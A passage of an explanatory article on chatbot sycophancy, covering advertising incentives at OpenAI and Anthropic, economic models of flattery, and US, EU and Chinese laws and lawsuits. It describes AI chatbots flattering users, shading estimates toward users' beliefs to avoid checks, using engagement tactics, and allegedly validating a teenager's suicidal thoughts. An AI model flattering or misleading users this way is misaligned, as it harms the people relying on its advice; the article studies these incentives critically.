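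OpenAI's published rules address part of this criticism. Under them, the company keeps chats from advertisers, labels ads and doesn't place them in conversations about personal health problems. But Hitzig's argument is also about OpenAI itself, which can read the archive and will decide whether to keep the rules. Facebook, for example, weighed fixes to its ranking system against the engagement it might lose. In its August post, OpenAI repeated its principles and said its measures of trust had remained strong. But it also announced plans for businesses to interact with people in "more native ways" in ChatGPT, which could blur the line between ads and answers.

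The best defense of advertising is that it pays for people who can't afford a subscription. Altman made this argument in February after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials about ads in AI. He called the company "dishonest" and said its expensive product served "rich people", according to AIChief. Hitzig writes that the two outcomes she fears most are a technology that manipulates people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can pay. She wants other ways of governing the data, and gives the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide whether researchers may use their health records.

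### Have ChatGPT's answers changed?

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. In March, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is weak evidence that the answers are unaffected, because people may keep trusting a chatbot whose advice has become biased. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described flattering and critical chatbots as objective about equally often.

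Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the brands appearing in ChatGPT's answers began to shift on December 1, 2025, and called this a "smoking gun". The timing doesn't show that advertising caused the shift, which began 46 days before OpenAI announced the ads and ten weeks before it showed any. OpenAI often changes its models and how they search the web, and either could have altered which brands appeared.

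A better test would ask the same questions from free accounts that see ads and free accounts with ads turned off, using the same model and no stored memories, and check whether one group received more product recommendations. This could detect an ad system that directly altered the answers. But if OpenAI retrained the shared model to steer everyone towards shopping, both groups would get the same biased answers. To detect that, researchers would need to compare answers over time and know what OpenAI had changed in training. CIPPIC wants the law to require independent audits and to keep the ad system separate from the model that writes the answers.

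### Why Claude has no ads

Anthropic gives its reasons in *Claude is a space to think*. People tell an AI more about themselves than they would type into a search engine, which makes them easier to influence. When someone mentions that they can't sleep, a chatbot can explore causes such as stress, habits or a noisy bedroom, but if it carries ads, it also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic adds that companies don't yet fully understand how a model turns the goals they set into behavior, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects.

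Anthropic objects even to ads that stay separate from Claude's answers, because they would give the company a reason to maximize how long and how often people use Claude. It points out that the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that products with ads tend to rely on them more over time, as managers build ad revenue into their targets.

These are serious arguments, but they also help Anthropic sell Claude. The promise distinguishes Anthropic from its largest rival, and the company built a Super Bowl campaign on that contrast. Anthropic also probably gives up less money by refusing ads than OpenAI would. Altman claims that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the entire US, so Anthropic would have a much smaller audience to sell to advertisers. The promise is not permanent either, since Anthropic says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs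 to reconsider.

Anthropic goes too far when it says that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The company depends on renewals. If a subscriber cancels because Claude criticized their business plan, Anthropic loses the same monthly fee whether the criticism was right or wrong. It also benefits from return visits, because people tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use.

Chatbots can also flatter users without advertising. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o almost ten months before ChatGPT showed its first ad. Removing ads takes away one reason to please users at their expense, but a company still has a reason to do so if it wants subscribers to renew.

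Business contracts may weaken the incentive to flatter, because the customer who pays often isn't the person using Claude. An employer that pays for Claude to check contracts or write code loses money when Claude approves bad work, even if the employee enjoyed the praise. But employers also look at whether their staff use the tools they pay for, so an assistant that people like is more likely to be renewed.

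## What economic models predict

An employer who renews a chatbot contract because the staff like the chatbot may never learn whether its advice was good. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why employees whose pay depends on their manager's opinion of their work tend to echo that manager.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a manager who wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. The manager has a rough estimate, and an employee can make a more accurate one by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, the manager can only reward the employee for coming close to the manager's own estimate. This encourages effort, because a more accurate estimate is more likely to be close to the manager's. But it also encourages the employee to guess what the manager thinks. If the employee's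 work gives an estimate of 100 but the employee knows the manager's estimate is 80, the employee earns the most by reporting 80.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Training on thumbs-up ratings creates a similar problem, since users often rate answers they can't check, and a user profile can reveal what they already think. An AI company could likewise stop training on ratings, but it would lose the useful information in a thumbs-down.

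### Readers who enjoy agreement

The manager in Prendergast's model wants the truth. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) instead assumes that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, though they also dislike blatant slant. Newspapers can please them without printing anything false. For example, if unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can quote a pessimistic economist under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", while another quotes an optimistic one under "Turnaround in Sight".

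Let *a* be the strength of readers' taste for agreement and *c* the strength of their dislike of slant. The most profitable report for readers who all share one belief is

report = [*a*/(*a* + *c*)] × belief + [*c*/(*a* + *c*)] × evidence

Readers with no taste for agreement (*a* = 0) get the plain evidence. For everyone else, competition lowers the newspaper's price but does not change its slant, because a rival that printed the plain evidence would please them less.

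The result changes when readers disagree. In an invented example, many people plan to open the same kind of café. Their first-year forecasts are spread evenly from a loss of $20,000 to a profit of $60,000, and the evidence points to a profit of $20,000. They dislike slant three times as strongly as they like agreement, so their beliefs get a weight of one-quarter.

| Who gives the advice | Most optimistic user hears | Most pessimistic user hears | Average error |
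|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser with one version for all | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Two rivals with one version each | $35,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Advisers that personalize | $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The single adviser slants its advice towards the average user's belief, which happens to match the evidence here. If most users were optimists, its advice would be too optimistic. The two rivals take extreme positions because the more they differ, the less they have to compete on price. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, each newspaper slants towards a position one and a half times as far from the center as the most extreme reader's belief.

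The last row extends the model by treating each user as a separate market. Personalization then produces more slant than a single shared version, but less than two rivals that have divided the public between them. General-purpose chatbots with one default model were closer to the single shared version, so this economic model gives some reason to expect cheap personalization to increase flattery.

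Mullainathan and Shleifer also describe a conscientious reader who reads both newspapers. If the newspapers slant in opposite directions, this reader can recover the whole story, because each prints the facts that the other omits. If they slant the same way, the second adds little. Personalization weakens this remedy, because two chatbots with similar profiles of a user may omit the same facts. Asking again without the profile, or as someone who holds the opposite view, might help more than asking a second chatbot.

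### Agreement as a sign of quality

Flattery can be profitable even if users care only about accuracy. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) starts from the fact that people who can't judge a source directly will reasonably trust it more when it says what they expected.

Suppose a user is 70% sure that a used car is sound and thinks their chatbot is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 80% of the time). An excellent chatbot would call such a car sound 70% of the time. A mediocre one that reported honestly would do so only 62% of the time, because it would mistake a sound car for an unsound one more often than the reverse. If the chatbot agrees that the car is sound, the user therefore has some reason to think the chatbot is excellent.

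| What the user learns | Chance that the chatbot is excellent |
|---|---|
| It agreed, and the truth never came out | 53% |
| It disagreed, and the truth never came out | 44% |
| It turned out to be right | 56% |
| It turned out to be wrong | 0% |

Suppose a mediocre chatbot concludes that the car is faulty, and this conclusion is 63% likely to be correct. Agreeing with the user gives the company a better reputation if the user will never find out. If the user is sure to find out, honesty gives the company an expected reputation of 35%, compared with 20% for agreeing. In this example, honesty gives the better expected reputation when the chance of finding out is above about 38%.

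The example assumes that the user expects honest answers, whereas in the full model people know that a source may slant what it reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro still predict less bias when people get independent evidence of the truth, and they find that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. They also show that bias can leave everyone worse off, including the companies.

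### Avoiding a check

Cheng and Reshidi reach a different result for answers that are estimates, such as a price or a risk. (This is Xiaoyu Cheng of Florida State University, not Myra Cheng, who led the experiments in *Science*.) In their model, a company advertises how accurate its chatbot is on some tasks, but a user asking about law or taxes doesn't know whether it is as accurate there. The company wants each answer to look as if it came from a chatbot as accurate as advertised.

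Agreeing with users isn't enough to make a chatbot look accurate. An accurate chatbot's answers depend more on its evidence and less on what the user expected, so they are bolder. A less accurate chatbot would therefore have to exaggerate to look accurate. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, makes a related argument about people who try to appear talented by defying instructions.

In Cheng and Reshidi's main numerical case, the advertised chatbot would put 97% of the weight on its evidence, while the real one should put only 30%. If users never check its answers, the company does best by increasing the distance between the chatbot's honest estimate and the user's view by 80%. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the best increase is 19%. If they check every answer, it is still 6%.

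Flattery appears when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Suppose a user thinks a renovation will cost $10,000, while the chatbot's best estimate is $13,000, with a typical error of $3,000. The user checks 15% of answers that match their own view, and 5 percentage points more for each $1,000 of difference. When the advertised accuracy is close to perfect, the company's problem reduces to choosing the answer with the lowest value of

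chance of a check × expected squared error

The expected squared error is the chatbot's uncertainty (3² = 9, in thousands of dollars squared) plus the squared distance between its answer and its best estimate.

| Answer | Chance of a check | Expected squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (the user's view) | 15% | 18 | 2.7 |
| $11,000 | 20% | 13 | 2.6 |
| $12,000 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
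| $13,000 (the honest answer) | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| $14,000 | 35% | 10 | 3.5 |

The company does best if the chatbot answers $12,000, even though nobody in this example has rewarded agreement. Shading the answer by $1,000 makes a check less likely and adds little to the error that a check would reveal. If the chatbot's typical error were only $1,000, the best answer would be about $12,900, because a check would hurt the company less.

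Cheng and Reshidi conclude that a company would still have this reason to flatter even if it removed every reward for agreement from its training. More checking doesn't fully solve the problem either, since checking all answers at the same rate can lead back to exaggeration.

The company can slant an answer toward a user's beliefs only if it knows them. In the model, the user has conveyed those beliefs to the chatbot. A profile could supply them even when the question is neutral, so cheap personalization would give the company an incentive to flatter users in more conversations.

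The model also assumes that users know the company's policy for turning estimates into answers, which is unrealistic for most people. Companies probably don't calculate such a policy either. But if users tend to leave after catching an error, training that rewards return visits could push a chatbot toward the behavior the model predicts.

### Users who expect flattery

How much harm slanted answers do depends on what users make of them. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model in which a chatbot sends each user

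message = evidence + slant × leaning

where the leaning is +1 for a user inclined towards a high number and −1 for one inclined towards a low number. A user who expects a certain slant subtracts it before taking the advice into account. The gap between two opposed users then changes by

*w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

where *w* is the weight that users give to the corrected advice. For example, two siblings think their late mother's house is worth $440,000 and $360,000. The evidence points to $400,000, and each gives equal weight to their own view and the advice.

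| Actual slant | Slant they expect | High sibling's conclusion | Low sibling's conclusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | $440,000 | $360,000 | $80,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $420,000 | $380,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $430,000 | $370,000 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $440,000 | $360,000 | $80,000 |
| $70,000 | $20,000 | $445,000 | $355,000 | $90,000 |

If the siblings fully expect the slant, it does no damage, because they recover the evidence exactly. Even naive siblings, who expect no slant, move closer together when the slant is $20,000. The advice drives them further apart only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half of their original disagreement. For that to happen, the chatbot would have to tell the optimist that the house is worth even more than the optimist thought.

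However, the model assumes that users know roughly how much slant to expect, including the average and how widely it varies. The more it varies, the less weight a sensible user gives to the advice. If uncertainty about the slant were as large as the uncertainty in the evidence, the siblings' weight on the advice would fall from one-half to one-third. Their gap would then shrink only to about $53,000 on average, even though they expected the right amount of slant.

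Personalization could make it harder for people to tell how much a chatbot flatters them. When a chatbot flatters everyone to the same degree, people can learn this from each other by sharing its responses, as they did with screenshots in April 2025. They learn much less from sharing responses when the degree of flattery varies from person to person.

### Why personalization might protect users

The strongest argument on the other side comes from *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). They model several companies that each want to influence what users do, such as a drug maker whose chatbot might steer doctors towards its own products. Each company commits to a policy for its chatbot, and each user then picks the chatbot that serves them best. Collina and colleagues prove that if the companies can personalize, competition can give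 every user nearly the best advice available, even if no company shares any user's interests.

The proof needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- A company's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's action. What it gains from one user doesn't depend on what another does.
- Each user's own benefit is a weighted sum of what different companies want from that user, with no negative weights. The companies' biases have to differ enough that some mix of them matches the user's interests.

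If a user's benefit is a mix of the companies' gains, the user won't get poor advice in equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its policy. If the advice were poor, any of the companies could attract the user by offering the best possible policy. Since none does, none would gain from the user's better decision, so the user wouldn't benefit from it either. If the user's benefit is only approximately a mix of the companies' gains, the user can lose an amount that depends on the size of the approximation errors.

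The benchmark is the best advice any of these companies could give using only information they all have. Better advice may be possible, because one company may know something the others don't.

A single policy for everyone can fail under the same condition. In a simplified version of Collina and colleagues' example, Ann and Ben each want to find the one suitable product out of 20. Finding it is worth 1 to each of them, and buying nothing is worth 0.1. Company A earns 1/3 if Ann finds the right product and 2/3 if Ben buys nothing. Company B's interests are the reverse.

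| Policies | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit | Each company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone, in the bad equilibrium | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| Personalized | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

With a single policy, Company A can't help Ann without also helping Ben, and it would lose more from helping Ben than it would gain from helping Ann. Company B is in the same position, so both chatbots say nothing useful, and Ann and Ben buy nothing. With personalized policies, Company A helps Ann and Company B helps Ben. Both companies end up with less than if neither had helped, but neither can gain by withholding help alone. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result in which competing firms that set a separate price for each customer drive prices down.

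Personalization also protects existing users when someone whose interests violate the condition joins the market. Existing users keep their guarantee under personalized policies but can lose it under a single policy.

This result differs from the earlier example, in which users who disliked flattery protected everyone else as long as there was one default, because the two describe different businesses. The company in the earlier example sold subscriptions and feared losing customers. The companies in this model care only about what users do after getting advice, so they resemble advertisers more than subscription businesses.

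### When users mistake approval for value

The proof also assumes that users try the chatbots and pick the one that leads to the best decisions for them. Suppose honest advice is worth 8 out of 10 to a user and flattering advice is worth 3, but the honest advice feels like a 5 and the flattering advice like a 7. This user wouldn't switch to a company that offered honest advice, as the proof requires. Competition would instead reward the company that flattered this user best, and personalization would let it do so without driving away people who prefer honesty.

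Smaller mistakes do less damage. If the two-part condition holds exactly and a user misjudges each chatbot's value by at most one point, then by the same reasoning they end up at most two points below the benchmark. If the shortfall were any larger, they would still switch to the better chatbot. But the user in the example misjudges the flattering advice by four points, which is enough to keep them using it.

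Collina and colleagues tested their condition on survey answers, with American demographic groups representing users and language models representing companies. As they added more models, a weighted mix of the models' predicted answers matched each group's answers better, though some groups, such as very conservative people, were harder to match. This supports the idea that a varied market can cover varied tastes. But the models didn't compete for users, and the researchers measured an answer's value to a group by how many of the group's members had chosen it. The test therefore treats approval as value and can't show what happens when the two differ.

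Users can also switch freely in this model. In a real market, a chatbot with two years of memories about a user may give better answers than a more honest rival with none, which makes switching harder.

### Predictions and evidence

The models make different predictions about where flattery should appear, and some evidence bears on each.

| Model | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prendergast | More weight on users' ratings produces more flattery | OpenAI added a signal based on ratings before its April 2025 update, but changed other things too |
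| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Competition alone doesn't remove slant | All 102 other language models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's leaning |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Less slant where users later learn the truth | Chatbots are more sycophantic on matters of opinion than on questions with a correct answer |
| Cheng and Reshidi | Flattery varies with a chatbot's accuracy on the topic and with how users check | Chatbots give in to a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary math |
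| Conlon and Schwardmann | Experienced users are harder to mislead | AI advice brought opposed participants closer together if they used AI at least weekly |
| Collina and colleagues | Users choose chatbots that improve their decisions | In choices about money, a newer model attracted users and extra flattery didn't |

The topic comparisons in the third and fourth rows come from two studies that Cheng and Reshidi cite, and neither is a clean test. People can check arithmetic more easily than international law, but chatbots are also better at arithmetic, and a chatbot with high confidence in an answer should be less likely to give way. A better test would hold the topic fixed and tell some users that they will learn the correct answer later. Cheng and Reshidi also assume that people check surprising answers more often, but they don't measure this.

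One prediction of Cheng and Reshidi's model could distinguish it from Prendergast's. If a company stopped rewarding approval in training but still trained its chatbot to look reliable, Prendergast's argument implies that most of the flattery should disappear, while Cheng and Reshidi's implies that some would remain if users still checked surprising answers much more often than expected ones. In their model, flattery fades both when a chatbot is nearly as accurate as advertised and when it has almost no information about the topic and must exaggerate to look accurate, so flattery wouldn't necessarily be worst where the chatbot falls furthest short of its advertised accuracy.

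Conlon and Schwardmann built their model to explain their own results, so those results aren't an independent test of it. Other evidence on whether users discount flattery is mixed. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some Reddit users explained that human raters had taught ChatGPT to agree, and one dismissed its agreement as "validation, not understanding". People who think this way probably discount praise. But few participants in Myra Cheng's experiments seem to have noticed the slant they would need to correct for.

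Collina and colleagues' optimistic result depends most on how well users judge value, and this ability seems to vary by subject. In the experiments, people making economic decisions came to prefer a better model, while people discussing their own quarrels preferred a chatbot that took their side to a critical one. Competition between personalized chatbots is therefore more likely to improve advice about savings than about a quarrel with a partner.

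## Laws and lawsuits

Competition may not stop a chatbot from taking someone's side in a quarrel, but a law could make that less profitable. Lawmakers can restrict the methods that bring users back, make companies pay for harm, or help people check answers. American states began mostly with warnings. In 2026 a few also restricted flattery, but only for children.

### California's SB 243

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or business tasks, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT could meet the law's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of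 Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers, because coverage can depend on whether repeated contact counts as "sustained".

The law gives operators, the companies that offer these chatbots in California, several duties:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- They must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
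- They must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

None of these duties concerns flattery. A chatbot could praise every plan a teenager has and still comply, as long as it suggested a break every three hours. Few users would see that reminder, since half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer. The disclosure probably won't make people more skeptical. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on their judgment. SB 243 therefore raises the expected cost of some severe harms, but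 it doesn't reduce the gain from retaining users or help anyone check an answer.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, has the same limits. It also requires a suicide protocol and reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and it protects adults as well as minors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion laws by mid-2026 and lists New York among five that require reminders every three hours for all users.

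### The clause California dropped

An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Slot machines hold players' attention with unpredictable rewards, and a companion app could do the same with an occasional declaration of love. A later draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025, would have required operators to publish summaries of audits. The final law contains neither requirement.

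The text of the law contains no reason for the change. The clause was probably too broad. Almost any good product encourages people to use it more, and even a chatbot that praises only good work gives praise at unpredictable intervals.

### Washington and Oregon

The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep an AI companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximize the time they spend with it. This applies to rewards "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so a steady stream of compliments given for either purpose can also break the law.

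The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or aim a chatbot at minors. The techniques listed in the law include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", prompting a minor to come back for companionship, and encouraging minors to rely only on the chatbot for emotional support.

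Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike SB 243, they lower the gain from retention by forbidding some of the methods that produce it. They also forbid making minors feel guilty for saying goodbye, though Oregon's wording doesn't clearly cover the "one more thing" tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

A company's purpose will often be hard to prove. Nobody at Chai had to design praise to prolong conversations, because the reward model gave higher scores to whatever replies kept people writing. A lawyer could argue that choosing to train on continued conversation revealed the company's purpose. But a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings could answer that it wanted satisfied users, not longer chats.

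The two laws also cover different products. Washington's definition is broad, like California's. Oregon's covers only chatbots that retain information to personalize their replies, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A chatbot that remembers everything but never starts a personal conversation might fall outside Oregon's law, even if it flatters. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) warns businesses that the bill's ambiguous and undefined terms could unintentionally make it apply to them.

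### When does a $1,000 claim matter?

Oregon's law, like SB 243, lets an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation. It doesn't define how to count violations, as PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* points out, and the count could decide whether flattery pays. In the earlier lifetime-value example, flattery added $25 to the value of a user who liked it. The expected cost of damages for each such user is

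chance of a successful claim × number of violations × $1,000

Suppose one in 10,000 flattered minors sues and wins.

| How the court counts | Violations per successful claim | Expected cost per flattered user |
|---|---|---|
| Once per user | 1 | $0.10 |
| Once per day for a month | 30 | $3 |
| Once per flattering message | 300 | $30 |

Only the last way of counting violations makes flattery unprofitable. If the court counted one violation per user, one flattered user in 40 would have to win for flattery to be unprofitable. That is unlikely because the law requires an injury, and users who enjoy praise rarely see it as one. A class action could raise the number of successful claims, and legal fees would add to the cost.

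Washington's law sets no minimum damages of its own. It relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue over injuries to their business or property. A teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot may have no such injury. The state's attorney general can also enforce the act, so companies could face legal action even if no individual sues.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California adopted SB 1119, a much stricter law for children. It is named after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI, and most of it applies from July 1, 2027. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. That bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversations.

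The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. They must also try to prevent the chatbot from suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

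An earlier draft of the bill targeted agreement rather than praise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June version defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. It restricted validation likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The difference matters when a chatbot agrees with a child's bad plan without praising the child.

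| Text | What it restricts for minors | Does it cover calm agreement with a bad plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's law | Excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use | Probably not |
| Oregon's law | Rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behavior or maximize time | Only if agreement counts as an affirmation |
| California's June draft | Validation that mainly serves engagement and impairs autonomy | Yes, in serious cases |
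| California's final law | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Probably not |

California's final wording is easier to apply than the draft's, because a judge can read a transcript and decide whether the praise was excessive. But it targets praise, which seemed to matter less than one-sided arguments in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The draft was also flawed, because it didn't require the validation to be wrong. A tutor who correctly tells a student that an essay is good might also keep that student coming back.

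The law's default settings may have more effect than its wording on praise. Unless a linked parent changes these settings, a child's chatbot will not remember past conversations or send push notifications, and the child will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

Turning off memory prevents a company from using months of a child's chats to learn which compliments work, and it should also reduce the unplanned flattery that profiles can cause. For users aged 16 and 17, the company can still store a conversation the user wants to continue, as long as it doesn't build a lasting profile from it. The law also allows information needed to follow a user's preferences. Even without memory, a shared model can respond to hints within one conversation, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

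The time limits affect only the heaviest users. They may cost a company with flat subscriptions nothing, but an app that sells ads has more to lose, and the law also restricts its ads. Operators can't use personal information from the conversation to target ads at a child, except to match an ad to an interest in a product that the child expressed in that session.

Under SB 243 and Washington's law, a company can avoid some duties by not knowing that a user is a minor. Adam's Law largely closes this gap by requiring operators to determine each user's age or apply the child protections to all users. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), the definition in Adam's Law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, as SB 243's does.

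The new law removes SB 243's duties to known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July. California may therefore require less protection for minors during those six months than it did in 2026.

Public prosecutors can sue under Adam's Law, as can a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf. Independent auditors will check operators' compliance, with the first audits of existing chatbots due by January 1, 2029. The law lowers the gain from retaining children as users and raises the expected cost of harming them. Neither Adam's Law nor the Washington and Oregon laws require a chatbot to show its sources, point out what it doesn't know or present the other side of a quarrel, so they do little to help users check its advice.

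### What the rules cost

Some child-safety groups wanted Adam's Law to be stronger, while business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June version too prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The concern is reasonable because many of the costs are fixed. If an audit cost $200,000, a company with 20,000 users would pay $10 per user, but one with 200 million users would pay a tenth of a cent. The law reduces this burden by letting one audit cover several similar chatbots and by accepting audits a company has already done under comparable laws.

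Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The company had earlier worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, but they abandoned the measure. OpenAI may have supported the law out of real concern for children, but it can also absorb the costs more easily than a small competitor can.

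Adults may have to prove their age, and give up some privacy, to use a chatbot's memory. An operator that doesn't check ages must leave memory off until it actually knows that a user isn't a child. A phone app can receive a user's age bracket from the operating system, but a website may need other evidence. California's proposed regulations would permit age estimates from a user's face, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm a user's age group without revealing anything else. They wouldn't accept a user's own statement.

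Adults also get no protection from flattery in return. That leaves out most of the people in the experiments.

Rules on what a chatbot can write also raise a free-speech problem. US courts usually apply stricter review to laws that depend on the content of speech, and deciding whether praise is excessive requires reading what the chatbot wrote. Limits on push notifications or session length are easier to defend as rules about a product. Rules for feeds raise objections too. Newsom signed a separate law that requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban and would cut young people off from essential information.

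### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator proposed broader limits on engagement in December 2025. Its draft rules for human-like AI services would bar providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. They would also require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Unlike the American rules on praise, the limits on design goals would cover adults. These limits could reduce what companies gain by retaining users, but a company's purpose would be difficult to prove here too.

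The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation of adults and children since February 2025. The ban applies when a technique is purposefully manipulative or deceptive, substantially impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

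These fines are far larger than Oregon's $1,000, but ordinary flattery would rarely meet every part of the test. A chatbot might meet it by encouraging someone to stop taking essential medicine, but probably not by praising a mediocre poem so that the user renews a subscription, because that harm is too small. The ban therefore raises the expected cost of extreme cases but leaves most of the gain from flattery intact. A Digital Fairness Act, on which the European Commission began consulting in July 2025, could cover smaller harms. It is meant to address addictive design and dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

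### Questions from regulators

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm to children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. When the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, it took until September 2024 to publish its report.

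Good answers would settle some questions that outside researchers can't. A month before the orders, the former officials at Georgetown Law suggested asking whether companies pay executives according to user growth or daily messages per user. They also wanted to know whether companies had tested the effect of longer memory on paid subscriptions, and whether the results had influenced how much their chatbots remember. An inquiry alone doesn't change how much flattery earns, but internal tests that link flattery to revenue would make a later lawsuit much easier to win.

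State attorneys general have suggested that existing law may apply to AI flattery. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Chai, and called sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns. They urged the companies to test for such outputs before release and to recall products if they couldn't stop dangerous outputs. The letter warns companies that the attorneys general might treat flattery of adults as a consumer-protection matter too, although it isn't a court ruling.

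### Suing over a chatbot's design

The best-known lawsuit against a companion app is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had made him emotionally dependent and drawn him into sexual conversations. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

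That distinction is hard to apply to flattery, because a single compliment looks like expression, while the decision to train a model on whatever keeps people talking looks like design. No higher court resolved the question in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several other families' suits. They didn't disclose the amounts.

Lawsuits seem to have affected Character.AI's business. After facing several, the company announced that it would bar users under 18, giving up whatever they would have been worth to it.

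*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. According to the complaint, ChatGPT validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help before he died. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described these claims as allegations. If a court held OpenAI liable for this kind of validation, the company would have to pay damages for one of the gravest forms of sycophancy, even without a law that mentions flattery.

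Trials over social media give some idea of how much lawsuits could cost AI companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, or about 26 minutes of Facebook's 2020 revenue. But lawyers have filed thousands of similar claims, and if 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, it would owe $8.4 billion. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law in a case about child safety on its platforms. Meta disputed both verdicts.

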